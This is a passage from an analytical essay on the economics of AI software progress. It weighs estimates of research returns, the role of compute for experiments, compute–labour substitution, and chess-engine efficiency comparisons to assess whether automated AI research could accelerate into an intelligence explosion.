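Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assume that efficiency depends only on the date, so every developer in a given year has equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data and underestimates the rate of progress. The estimate is too high if good algorithms let a laboratory outperform its rivals with less data.

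Whitfill thinks the sign is hard to know in advance, but he points to some evidence. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, the exponent linking data to error is about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from their observational record. The rate of progress is a fraction with this exponent in the denominator, so their estimate of the rate could be nine times too high. Correcting the threefold figure for this would leave a gain of about 13% a year and an r of about 0.1.

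The figure of 0.1 is too tentative to use as an estimate. Whitfill calls the factor of nine very much a first pass, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when good algorithms were paired with large datasets and as 93% when they were paired with small ones, but he warns that these magnitudes depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ. Still, Ho, whose own paper Whitfill criticizes, accepts the point as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

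*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) accounts for differences between developers by giving each company and each model its own efficiency, separate from the progress that all developers share. Shared progress raised effective computing power 7.5-fold over the study period. This is a total, not a yearly rate, so it can't be used directly to calculate research returns.

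### Better data and larger training runs

If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to reconcile with two designs that do not look very different. Much of the efficiency gap may come from differences in training data.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data has contributed far more to progress than most algorithmic changes of the past few years. Developers once trained on raw web text and now use heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. In experiments reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, data also accounted for most of the gain. The experiments used small models, though, and the essay acknowledges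 that large models may have enough spare capacity to cope with poor text.

The estimate of r counts the efficiency gains from better data but omits what laboratories pay outside companies for it, which appears in neither their headcount nor their computing bills. Ho reports that Surge AI, one such company, had revenue of over $1 billion and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. If this spending has grown faster than the measured inputs, which grew 3.2-fold a year, r is too high, and if it has grown more slowly, r is too low.

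Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model, raises measured efficiency because estimates usually count only the small model's own training computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found fast progress, which is one reason Ho doubts that data explains all of it.

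Training runs have also grown much larger, and some algorithms save more computation at larger scale. Ho cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation to match the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The total gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the size of training runs in 2024 and 2025 according to the paper's long-run trend line. Most of that gain comes from the transformer itself and from the corrected balance between model size and data. A laboratory that adopted both and then did no further research would appear to make steady progress by training larger models.

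That gain works out to 2.23-fold a year, which would give an r of about 0.7. Even this estimate counts gains from larger training runs as the result of research. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figure at 10^23 is an extrapolation to 100,000 times the largest scale tested. The experiments also left out the later stages of training.

The older statistical record could not have revealed the effect. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these predicted held-out models almost as well as the version they chose. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and rejects the claim of exponential gains in training efficiency, partly on the grounds that some of the most important changes, such as training on human feedback, cannot be expressed as an efficiency figure.

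Ho concludes that the faster efficiency figures make accelerating progress look more likely, but that the dependence on scale outweighs them, so he now considers acceleration less likely than he did before.

### Research from outside the field and outside the company

The transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network. Computer vision researchers had already shown that these connections were useful. Papers on language do not include that work, and OpenAI's payroll and computing bills do not include the university research its staff draw on.

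Ho and Whitfill think leaving out research done outside the companies probably makes r too low, because staff and computing power have grown more slowly at universities than at the companies. If half the effective effort came from outside and grew at 0.35 a year, combined effort would grow at 0.75 a year, and r would rise from 0.96 to about 1.5. They did not make this correction because many vision papers have nothing to do with language models, and nobody has a good data series for computing power at universities. However, they also note that ideas from outside the companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they work at frontier scale.

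*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well staff and computing power substitute for each other, rather than to estimate research returns. An estimate of returns from the same data would leave out research done at universities.

A forecaster who raises r to account for outside research also has to lower the assumed jump in research effort. If one company automates its own laboratory, the outside half of the effort does not multiply with it, at least at first, so raising r alone would exaggerate the acceleration.

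### Can these estimates replace the narrow ones?

The direct and narrow estimates agree, since the laboratory estimate is about 1 to 2 for central efficiency rates and the plausible range for the narrow fields is 0.5 to 4. This agreement is weak evidence because ranges this wide would probably overlap even if the true returns differed. The paper count adds little, since it differs from the image-recognition estimate only in its list of papers. The laboratory estimate is better evidence because it uses data on the staff and computing power of a company that builds frontier models.

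The laboratory sum is not precise enough to show whether r is above 1. That depends on whether efficiency improves by more or less than 3.2-fold a year, and Ho's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50. The chess estimate has a much smaller standard error, 0.15, but this measures how precisely the data determine r for Stockfish, not how much Stockfish differs from GPT-6. For a forecast about language models, the laboratory sum is the better starting point, with the narrow fields as a check on the method.

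A more precise estimate of r would not by itself show whether progress can sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, two of them at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, multiplies r by the effect of better software on AI capability and the effect of greater capability on research effort. The product must exceed 1 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The economists have almost no evidence on the link from capability to research effort, so they worked out how strong it would have to be. One extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research effort by about 15%, and a rough calculation from the past two years suggests that the current effect is smaller. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) calls this calibration very loose, a first draft, and does not rule out a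 substantial acceleration.

All of these values also cover years when OpenAI's spending on computing power grew 3.7-fold annually. If hardware were fixed, Ho and Whitfill would reduce r to a third of its value, which would lower even the 2.0 from Ho's tenfold estimate to about 0.7.

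## How much research depends on compute for experiments

Ho and Whitfill cut r to a third because research needs experiments, and experiments on language models need chips. A developer can test a change to a chess engine by having the new version play thousands of fast games against the old one on ordinary computers. A change to a language model may work in a small model and fail in a large one, so a convincing test can require a training run nearly as large as those used for the best models. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips might have far more ideas than it could test.

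### What laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors, while the cost of the final runs is Epoch AI's own estimate. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2025 at about $9 billion.

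The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of training the companies' published models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
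| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's final-run share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites similar ratios for OLMo 3, an open family of models. Companies behind the frontier could in principle skip many experiments by copying what already works, which would fit MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. Epoch AI notes that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

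The other 80 to 90% of the spending covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Experiments also make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

Published advances have often needed far less compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They write that the papers that first explored many of the same techniques used similar, slightly larger scales. Perhaps finding candidate ideas costs little, and most of the money goes on learning which ones still work at full size. The spending figures can't confirm that. They also show only what laboratories buy when good researchers are scarce and expensive. If AI made thinking a thousand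 times cheaper, laboratories might organise research quite differently.

### What the Stockfish estimate measures

The input in the chess estimate is tests run on computers, not the hours developers spent thinking, which nobody recorded. The fitted r of 0.83 therefore describes how Stockfish's efficiency responds to more experiments.

How much this matters depends on how much thinking increased as the number of tests grew. If thinking grew in step with testing, 0.83 is the return to both together. If it stayed flat, 0.83 is the return to testing alone, and the return to both together is higher. Ho and Whitfill's weights for OpenAI, which assign about two thirds of research effort to computing power and one third to people, allow a rough estimate of the return to extra thinking with testing held fixed. That return would be about 0.27 if thinking had kept pace with tests and about 0.41 if it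 had stayed flat. The weights for chess are surely different, but even if thinking had stayed flat, its return would exceed 1 only if its weight were more than about 55%.

A further mismatch is that the theory assumes better software raises research effort on the same chips. If a Stockfish test takes the same computer time however strong the engine is, a better engine doesn't allow more tests, and the only input anyone measured would stay constant on fixed hardware.

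The estimates for the other four narrow fields count authors but not computing power. This may not matter much for SAT solvers and linear programming, but it could matter a great deal for image recognition, where an experiment means training a network. The image-recognition ratio of 1.45 is based on an author count that grew about 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year. If computing power for vision experiments grew that fast and had two thirds of the weight in research input, with authors having the other third, the ratio would fall to about 0.8. That is the return when authors and computing power grow together. The return to extra authors alone would be about a third of that.

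### Adding experiments to the law

To see what fixed hardware does, research effort in the Jones law has to be split into experiment compute K and thinking L. The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas function:

I = K^ε L^(1−ε)

Here ε is the weight that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's compute share, about 0.67. Now let AI do the thinking, so that L = cA, and hold K fixed. The law becomes:

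(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant × A^((1−ε)λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if (1−ε)λ is larger than β. Since r = λ/β, r(1−ε) must exceed 1. With ε = 0.67, 1−ε is about one third, and multiplying by it puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r below 1, including the three from counts of papers. The OpenAI estimate falls from 0.96 to about 0.32.

Because the blended inputs grew at a rate of 1.15, software efficiency would have to grow at a rate of about 3.5, or about 30-fold a year, for the OpenAI estimate to get back to 1. That gain is inside Ho's 80% interval but three times his best guess. The required gain depends heavily on the compute share. It falls to 15-fold a year at a share of 0.59, the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range, and rises to more than 100-fold at 0.75.

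Suppose efficiency doubles every month when AI takes over, λ is 1, and r is 0.96. The first five doublings take a little over five months if research needs no experiments, but about 17 months if experiments have two thirds of the weight and hardware is fixed.

Cobb-Douglas is fairly generous to thinking all the same. Extra thinking helps less and less, but it never stops helping, and a million times more of it raises effort almost a hundredfold. Someone who believes that ideas are worthless until a chip has tested them will want a function with a limit. Economists use one called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

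I = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets how much compute matters at the start, and ρ sets how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the function is Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits output.

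K and L are measured relative to their levels on the day that AI takes over, so K, L and effort all start at 1. Suppose ρ = −0.4, which makes σ about 0.7, and the two inputs have equal weight. If L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^(−0.4) approaches 0. The bracket then approaches 0.5, and effort approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

| Thinking multiplied by | Effort: Cobb-Douglas, compute share 0.67 | Effort: Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | Effort: CES, ρ = −0.4, equal weights |
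|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 32 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 5.6 |

In the CES case with λ at 1, research never goes more than about six times faster than it did at the start, however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. With chess's λ of 0.39, it could at most double in speed. Improvements also keep getting harder to find, so progress slows down after the early boost.

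The limit depends heavily on ρ and on the weight given to compute. With equal weights it is 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 2 at ρ = −1, and if compute starts with the 0.67 weight, it is 2.7 at ρ = −0.4. The value of −0.4 fits what economists have found for machines and workers in manufacturing, but nobody knows how well those findings apply to an AI laboratory. Past data may not help much, because the CES column in the table stays close to the Cobb-Douglas column with the 0.67 share until thinking has grown a hundredfold. The two columns diverge only in the range that matters for an intelligence explosion, which no laboratory has yet entered.

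Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiments out of his 2026 model. He acknowledges that experiment compute may be a strong complement to research labour, and says that his conditions for an explosion don't cover the case in which experiment compute limits progress.

### An estimate from four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* attempts to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu first work out how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the old condition still holds and r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas condition applies. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

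Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys more computing power per employee, and σ measures the size of that response. If a 10% change in relative prices changes the ratio of compute to staff by 20%, σ is about 2, and if the ratio changes by only 5%, σ is about 0.5. They collected data on wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They ran two versions of the regression.

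| | Raw computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers need | Chip time of any kind | Runs close in size to the best model |
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error allowing for doubtful data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Implication | Easy substitutes | Near-perfect complements |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra thinking achieves nothing unless experiments increase too.

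The two versions give different answers because one uses the price of chips and the other uses the price of an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and laboratories shifted their spending heavily towards them. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something as it gets cheaper are treating it as a substitute for labour. But the training runs behind the best models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so a run at, say, a tenth of frontier size cost more each year, and its price rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on such runs, as companies do when they cannot easily use labour instead.

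Whitfill and Wu see merit in both versions. The raw-compute version has better data. But adding the size of training runs to the regression lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero, which should not have happened if the raw-compute version were correctly specified.

The near-frontier version has a serious weakness in its data. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute. They used a press report that the ratio of OpenAI's research spending to its training spending was 1 to 3 in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments a company could run is research compute divided by training compute, so in their data it never changes. They concede that their estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio moved. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the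 variation. The estimate of σ then depends on whether headcount responded to prices at a given level of training compute, and headcount included sales and operations staff.

The 1 to 3 ratio is itself doubtful. Epoch AI writes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, and its own estimate for final runs implies that other research used about nine times as much computing. An error that stayed the same every year would not matter, because the regression's constant would absorb it, but a ratio that drifted as laboratories grew would distort the results. The figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai cover one period each, so they can't be used to check for drift.

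Whitfill and Wu are two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which lists these findings as inconclusive. This seems right, because staff, budgets and training runs rose together at the four companies, leaving little independent variation to learn from. The economists would prefer an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper alternatives. One is to run the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour. The other is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

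### Making experiments cheaper

People who expect an explosion have a good reply, which is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of given quality, the same chips can train twice as many test models and run twice as many AI researchers. K and L then both rise in proportion to A, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. The compute share drops out of the condition, the CES limit disappears, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. On this argument, the estimates of r from narrow software fields are relevant again.

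Whether better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips depends on what the experiments have to show. If researchers need to know how an idea behaves at the frontier, the number of experiments stays the same, because better algorithms raise the effective size of the best model and of the test runs by the same factor. Whitfill and Wu make this point about the near-frontier version of their analysis. A laboratory could avoid this limit by freezing the size of its best model and using the compute saved to run more experiments. It would then have more efficient models for a while, but not the larger ones that the same chips could have trained.

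The efficiency of training models and the efficiency of running them might also improve at different rates. Experiments mostly use compute to train models, while AI systems doing research mostly use it to run them. If experiments and research labor are complements, the one whose efficiency improves more slowly limits the pace of research. In image recognition, at least, the two efficiencies improved about equally fast.

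Another reply is that small runs can predict large ones, so researchers rarely need a frontier-sized test. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a multiplier. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one frontier-sized run. A fixed multiplier raises the level of progress once, but it changes neither σ nor the condition for an explosion. For progress to keep accelerating, the multiplier would have to keep growing, with AI researchers learning to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs.

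Small training runs misled researchers in one well-known case. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a growing computing budget between a bigger model and more training text, but the rules favoured bigger models too strongly. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected them in 2022 in the Chinchilla paper. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a laboratory following the old rules at 2023 scale would have needed 3.7 times as much computation. Later work traced the mistake to the small size of Kaplan's models, a miscounted set of parameters and a badly chosen training schedule. More careful thought might have caught the last two without more compute, so the case only partly supports the view that research depends on compute for experiments.

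Better judgement could also reduce the number of wasted experiments. Denain and Wu assume that the chips in pre-training runs achieve 15 to 35% of their peak speed, and they expect experiments to do worse. Tireless AI engineers could presumably recover some of the lost speed. Moving from 15% to 35% would multiply useful computation by 2.3, with little further gain available. Choosing better ideas to test may offer a larger gain, since nobody has published how many of a laboratory's experiments turn out to be useless.

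AI systems that do research also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny, and OpenAI's total research compute was growing. If the stock of hardware is fixed, though, every chip running these systems is unavailable for experiments.

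### Hardware and software at a similar pace

In several fields, software has improved at roughly the same speed as hardware. Linear programming software became about nine times faster over two decades, while processors became about 21 times faster at the same task. In a contest between SAT solvers, old software on new hardware solved as many problems as new software on old hardware. Grace's survey of six fields found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If software progress depended only on researchers' effort, it would be odd for fields with very different workforces to improve at about the same pace as hardware. One explanation is that faster machines make software progress possible by allowing more experiments and making more demanding methods worth using. In that case, software progress would slow down if hardware stopped improving.

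The pattern is weak evidence, though, because the match is loose. For mixed-integer programs, the software gain was fiftyfold against the same 21-fold hardware gain. In image recognition, it was 44-fold over seven years in which Moore's law would have given about 11-fold. Software gains thus range from under half to four times the hardware rate. Growing demand could also explain the pattern, since money that flows into a field pays for both better machines and more programmers.

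The SAT contest is more directly relevant because the newer solvers performed well on the 1999 computer. Their methods didn't need modern hardware to be effective, though it may have helped researchers discover them. For language models, the evidence suggests that newer methods do need modern hardware to be effective.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 reported by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They measured each technique by how many times more computation a model needs to reach the same score without it. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, including the optimiser and the methods for encoding word positions and keeping internal numbers in range. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the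 switch from the older LSTM design, made the model 7.9 times more efficient, compared with 21.7 if the separate gains had multiplied.

That leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so they tested whether the gains grow with scale. They built a transformer without four of the components that became standard after 2017, and the modern version beat it by about the same factor at every size. The transformer's lead over the LSTM, however, widened with scale, and extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations, gives a factor of 352. Multiplying by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else gives about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of that combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

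A developer working with 10^16 operations throughout a decade would have gained only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law. Frontier laboratories gained far more because they spent more on computing power every year, and the transformer benefited more from the extra computing power than the LSTM did.

These numbers allow a rough guess at progress on fixed hardware. If a laboratory had kept a 2023-sized budget from 2017, when the transformer appeared, the Chinchilla correction and the smaller changes would have made it about ten times more efficient by 2023, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. With OpenAI's growth in inputs, this gives an r of about 0.3, before any reduction for the cost of experiments. Better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues put at up to threefold and left out of their total, would raise it to about 0.5. The guess also omits post-training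 and everything since 2023, and it compares six years of software progress with growth in effort from a later period, when effort was probably growing faster, so the true r could be well above these estimates.

The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from small models. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25% in either direction. The lead also widened within the tested range, which is direct evidence that doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

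An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works through an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Beyond that point there isn't enough compute to make use of them, so if T is fixed, capability stays at T² however many AI researchers are working on algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the capability that better algorithms add at a fixed budget depends on how large the budget is.

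Researchers can also miss useful methods if they test only small models. A method that helps only large models looks modest in a small test, and researchers without the chips for a large test would discard one that makes small models worse but large models better. Chess engine developers don't have this problem because they test the same engine that people will run.

The best reply, from the economists' own appendix, is that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their budgets were growing and those algorithms brought the largest gains. If hardware stopped growing, laboratories would have a reason to look for methods that get more from a run of fixed size. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. University laboratories already work under that constraint, so their record could help estimate how quickly researchers find such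 methods.

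## Efficiency gains and new abilities

Chess engines are judged only on how well they play, so developers can measure any improvement as the extra computing power the old engine would have needed to play as well as the new one. Each generation of language models can also do things that earlier ones could not do at all, and researchers have no agreed way to convert those new abilities into computation. An estimate of r for language models may therefore leave out a large part of the improvement, whereas an estimate for chess includes all of it.

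### The conversion rate in chess

Chess engines have ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. Erdil and colleagues turned a rating gain ΔE into a gain in efficiency with this formula:

efficiency gain = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

For 100 points, the fraction is 0.70 and the exponential is 2.01. A version of Stockfish that is 100 points stronger than another therefore plays about as well as the weaker one would with twice the computation. Each further 100 points doubles the equivalent computation, so 400 points correspond to about sixteen times as much. Stockfish's developers put version 14 at least 400 points ahead of a top engine from five years earlier, a gain of about 80 points a year. By the formula, that is a growth rate of 0.56 a year, close to the 55% that Erdil and colleagues found for 2013 to 2024.

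The exponential is a modelling choice. Elo has no natural zero, so doubling an engine's rating has no meaning. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the measure that should grow exponentially, at least eventually, when research effort does.

The constant 142.987 is less certain than its six digits imply, because it depends on the length of the games. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a blog post, reproduces Stockfish measurements in which a 1% increase in speed added 1.43 Elo points in games of about a minute a side and 2.10 in games of about ten seconds. The constant matches the longer games, while the shorter ones imply a constant of about 210, at which 100 points are equivalent to only 1.6 times the computation. Using 210 would rescale β without changing λ, so r for Stockfish would fall from 0.83 to about 0.56, a drop larger than the standard error of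 0.15.

The measurements also cover speedups of no more than about 16%, while Stockfish's efficiency grew more than a hundredfold in eleven years. If a stronger engine behaves like a weaker one with more time, each doubling of computation has added fewer points as Stockfish improved. Using a single constant to convert points into efficiency would therefore understate the later gains. Improvements would look harder to find than they were, so the fitted r would be too low.

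### The neural network of 2020

Computer chess has also changed method. Before August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions only with a formula that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts and tuned on Fishtest. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the new version kept the formula and added a small neural network, which takes basic facts about the position as input and was trained on the engine's evaluations of millions of positions. The engine still searched for the best move in the same way and still ran on ordinary processors.

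Early reports put the gain at about 100 points. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the neural version examined positions at half the speed. By the formula, halving the speed costs about 100 points, so the better judgement of each position must have been worth about 200, equivalent to four times the computation. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts the finished release's gain at 130 points, which converts to a 2.5-fold gain. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's documentation, puts the handwritten evaluation about 250 points behind by the time developers deleted it in August 2023, a factor of nearly six.

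A change of method does not by itself rule out the conversion. The old engine could have matched the new one with a few times more computing time because both performed the same task.

The jump does not fit the Jones law well. Erdil and colleagues allowed for sudden leaps in their fit, but leaps as large as the one in 2020 were uncommon even in histories they simulated from the fitted law. The effort data are also incomplete, because the method came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Fishtest's daily count of tests does not include the work of the shogi programmers who developed it. If chess is a guide to AI research, some of the largest gains will probably come from effort that nobody counted.

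### Uneven gains inside one field

Chess is also unusual in that programs have only one game to improve at. Erdil and colleagues describe software efficiency as having many dimensions, which researchers average into a single number. They note that progress on some SAT problems has been much faster than a doubling every two years, and on others much slower. In the contest between old and new SAT solvers, there were at least 18 problems that the best new solver could not solve on the 1999 computer but another new solver could.

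The efficiency gain also depends on the size of the problem. Suppose an old method needs n² steps for a problem of size n and a new one needs n × log₂ n. The new method is about 100 times faster when n is a thousand and about 50,000 times faster when n is a million. A single figure for the efficiency gain therefore only makes sense if it specifies which problems people want to solve.

Some narrow fields also gain something like new abilities. The ninefold gain in linear programming leaves out problems that the old solvers could not finish in reasonable time, and early image-recognition networks could hardly have reached 88% accuracy with any amount of computation. Researchers drop such cases or choose an easier target, so the published rates for narrow fields also miss some of the gain. Language models differ only in degree, but the difference is large. A language model that learns to run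 experiments is doing a different kind of work, whereas a SAT solver that can finish a new problem is still solving SAT problems, and users can usually say how much the extra problem matters.

Language models show the same unevenness on a larger scale. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. Excluding hardware, the gain from algorithms is about threefold a year for open models, but it still depends strongly on the score chosen.

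### Counting a new ability as extra copies

By Eth and Davidson's definition, a capability improvement counts as one doubling of software if it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. Doubling efficiency allows twice as many copies to run, so a new ability is measured by the number of extra copies of the old system that would produce the same output.

The definition assumes that some number of copies of an older model equals one copy of a newer one. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world, and if that is right, no number of them equals one copy of a current model. The assumption is much safer for two neighbouring generations, since the older model can usually do the same work less well. But an accelerating process would run through many generations, and the comparison becomes less meaningful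 with each one.

Even where some number of copies of the old model could match an improvement, that number depends on how well copies work together. Suppose a new model doubles the pace of research on the same chips. If λ is 1, twice as many copies of the old model would have done the same, and the improvement counts as one doubling. If λ is 0.4, as in chess, matching it would take 5.7 times as many copies, and the improvement counts as 2.5 doublings. If experiments are scarce, there may be no such number. In the case from the previous section, extra thinking can never speed up research more than about sixfold, so no number of copies could match a model that made research ten times faster by choosing better experiments.

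Nobody has measured this rate for AI researchers. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that capability gains are hard to measure and give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold a useful conversation and giving it a simple interface. ChatGPT was much more useful than GPT-3.5, but it is hard to say how many extra copies of GPT-3.5 would have matched the improvement.

### Whether the missing abilities raise r or lower it

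Eth and Davidson think that leaving out new abilities makes estimates of r too low. Efficiency figures measure how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so they exclude work that no earlier system could do with any amount of compute. They argue that this missing part may be larger than the efficiency gains, since most of AI's growing economic importance over the past decade came from new abilities rather than cheaper versions of old ones. Developers were also much more excited by the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mainly a cheaper GPT-3.5. If research output has grown faster than efficiency figures show, while effort has grown as measured, r is higher, so Eth and Davidson raise their estimate.

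The argument is sound within limits, but it can lead to double counting. When a laboratory uses a gain in training efficiency to train a larger model, the efficiency figure already includes at least part of the resulting new abilities. Ho's tenfold estimate also includes post-training, which produces much of a model's skill at conversation and long tasks. Adding an allowance for missing abilities might be reasonable for the older threefold figure, which covers only pre-training, but adding one to the tenfold figure would count some gains twice.

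Ho and Whitfill point out that r could also fall if the output is measured as intelligence. Most people imagine an intelligence explosion as AI systems becoming more intelligent, not more numerous. Intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective computing power, so each doubling of research effort would have produced a smaller gain in intelligence than in effective computing power.

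In chess, the estimate of r depends heavily on the choice of output. Stockfish gained about 80 rating points a year while its efficiency grew by about 75% a year. With rating as the output, growth is linear instead of exponential, so the estimate of r would fall towards zero as effort kept growing exponentially.

With intelligence as the output, however, the threshold of 1 would no longer apply. It marks the start of acceleration only when output is proportional to the research effort that the software supplies. A low r could still go with acceleration if each small gain in intelligence made AI systems much better at research, and Ho and Whitfill allow that the return to intelligence in research might be extremely high. But the nine economists found almost no evidence on how capability affects research effort, so switching to intelligence would replace one uncertain number with another.

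### Attempts at a rate for language models

One approach copies the chess method. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of post-training improvements, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, that estimated how much more training computation a model without the improvement would need to perform as well. Within a particular domain, a single improvement often had the same effect as increasing training computation more than fivefold, and occasionally about a hundredfold. Each estimate applies to only one domain, so together they do not give a rate of improvement for a whole model.

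Ho, Denain and colleagues came closer to an Elo scale with their single index of capability. Their average of 0.168 index units for each unit of natural-log computation corresponds to 142.987 Elo points in chess, so doubling training computation adds about 0.12 index units. The three LLaMA families imply rates from about 0.10 to 0.21, a twofold spread, compared with a 1.5-fold spread between fast and slow chess games. By that comparison, the language-model rate is not too imprecise to use. But the choice of family alone moves r from 1.2 to 2.6, which covers most of the disputed range.

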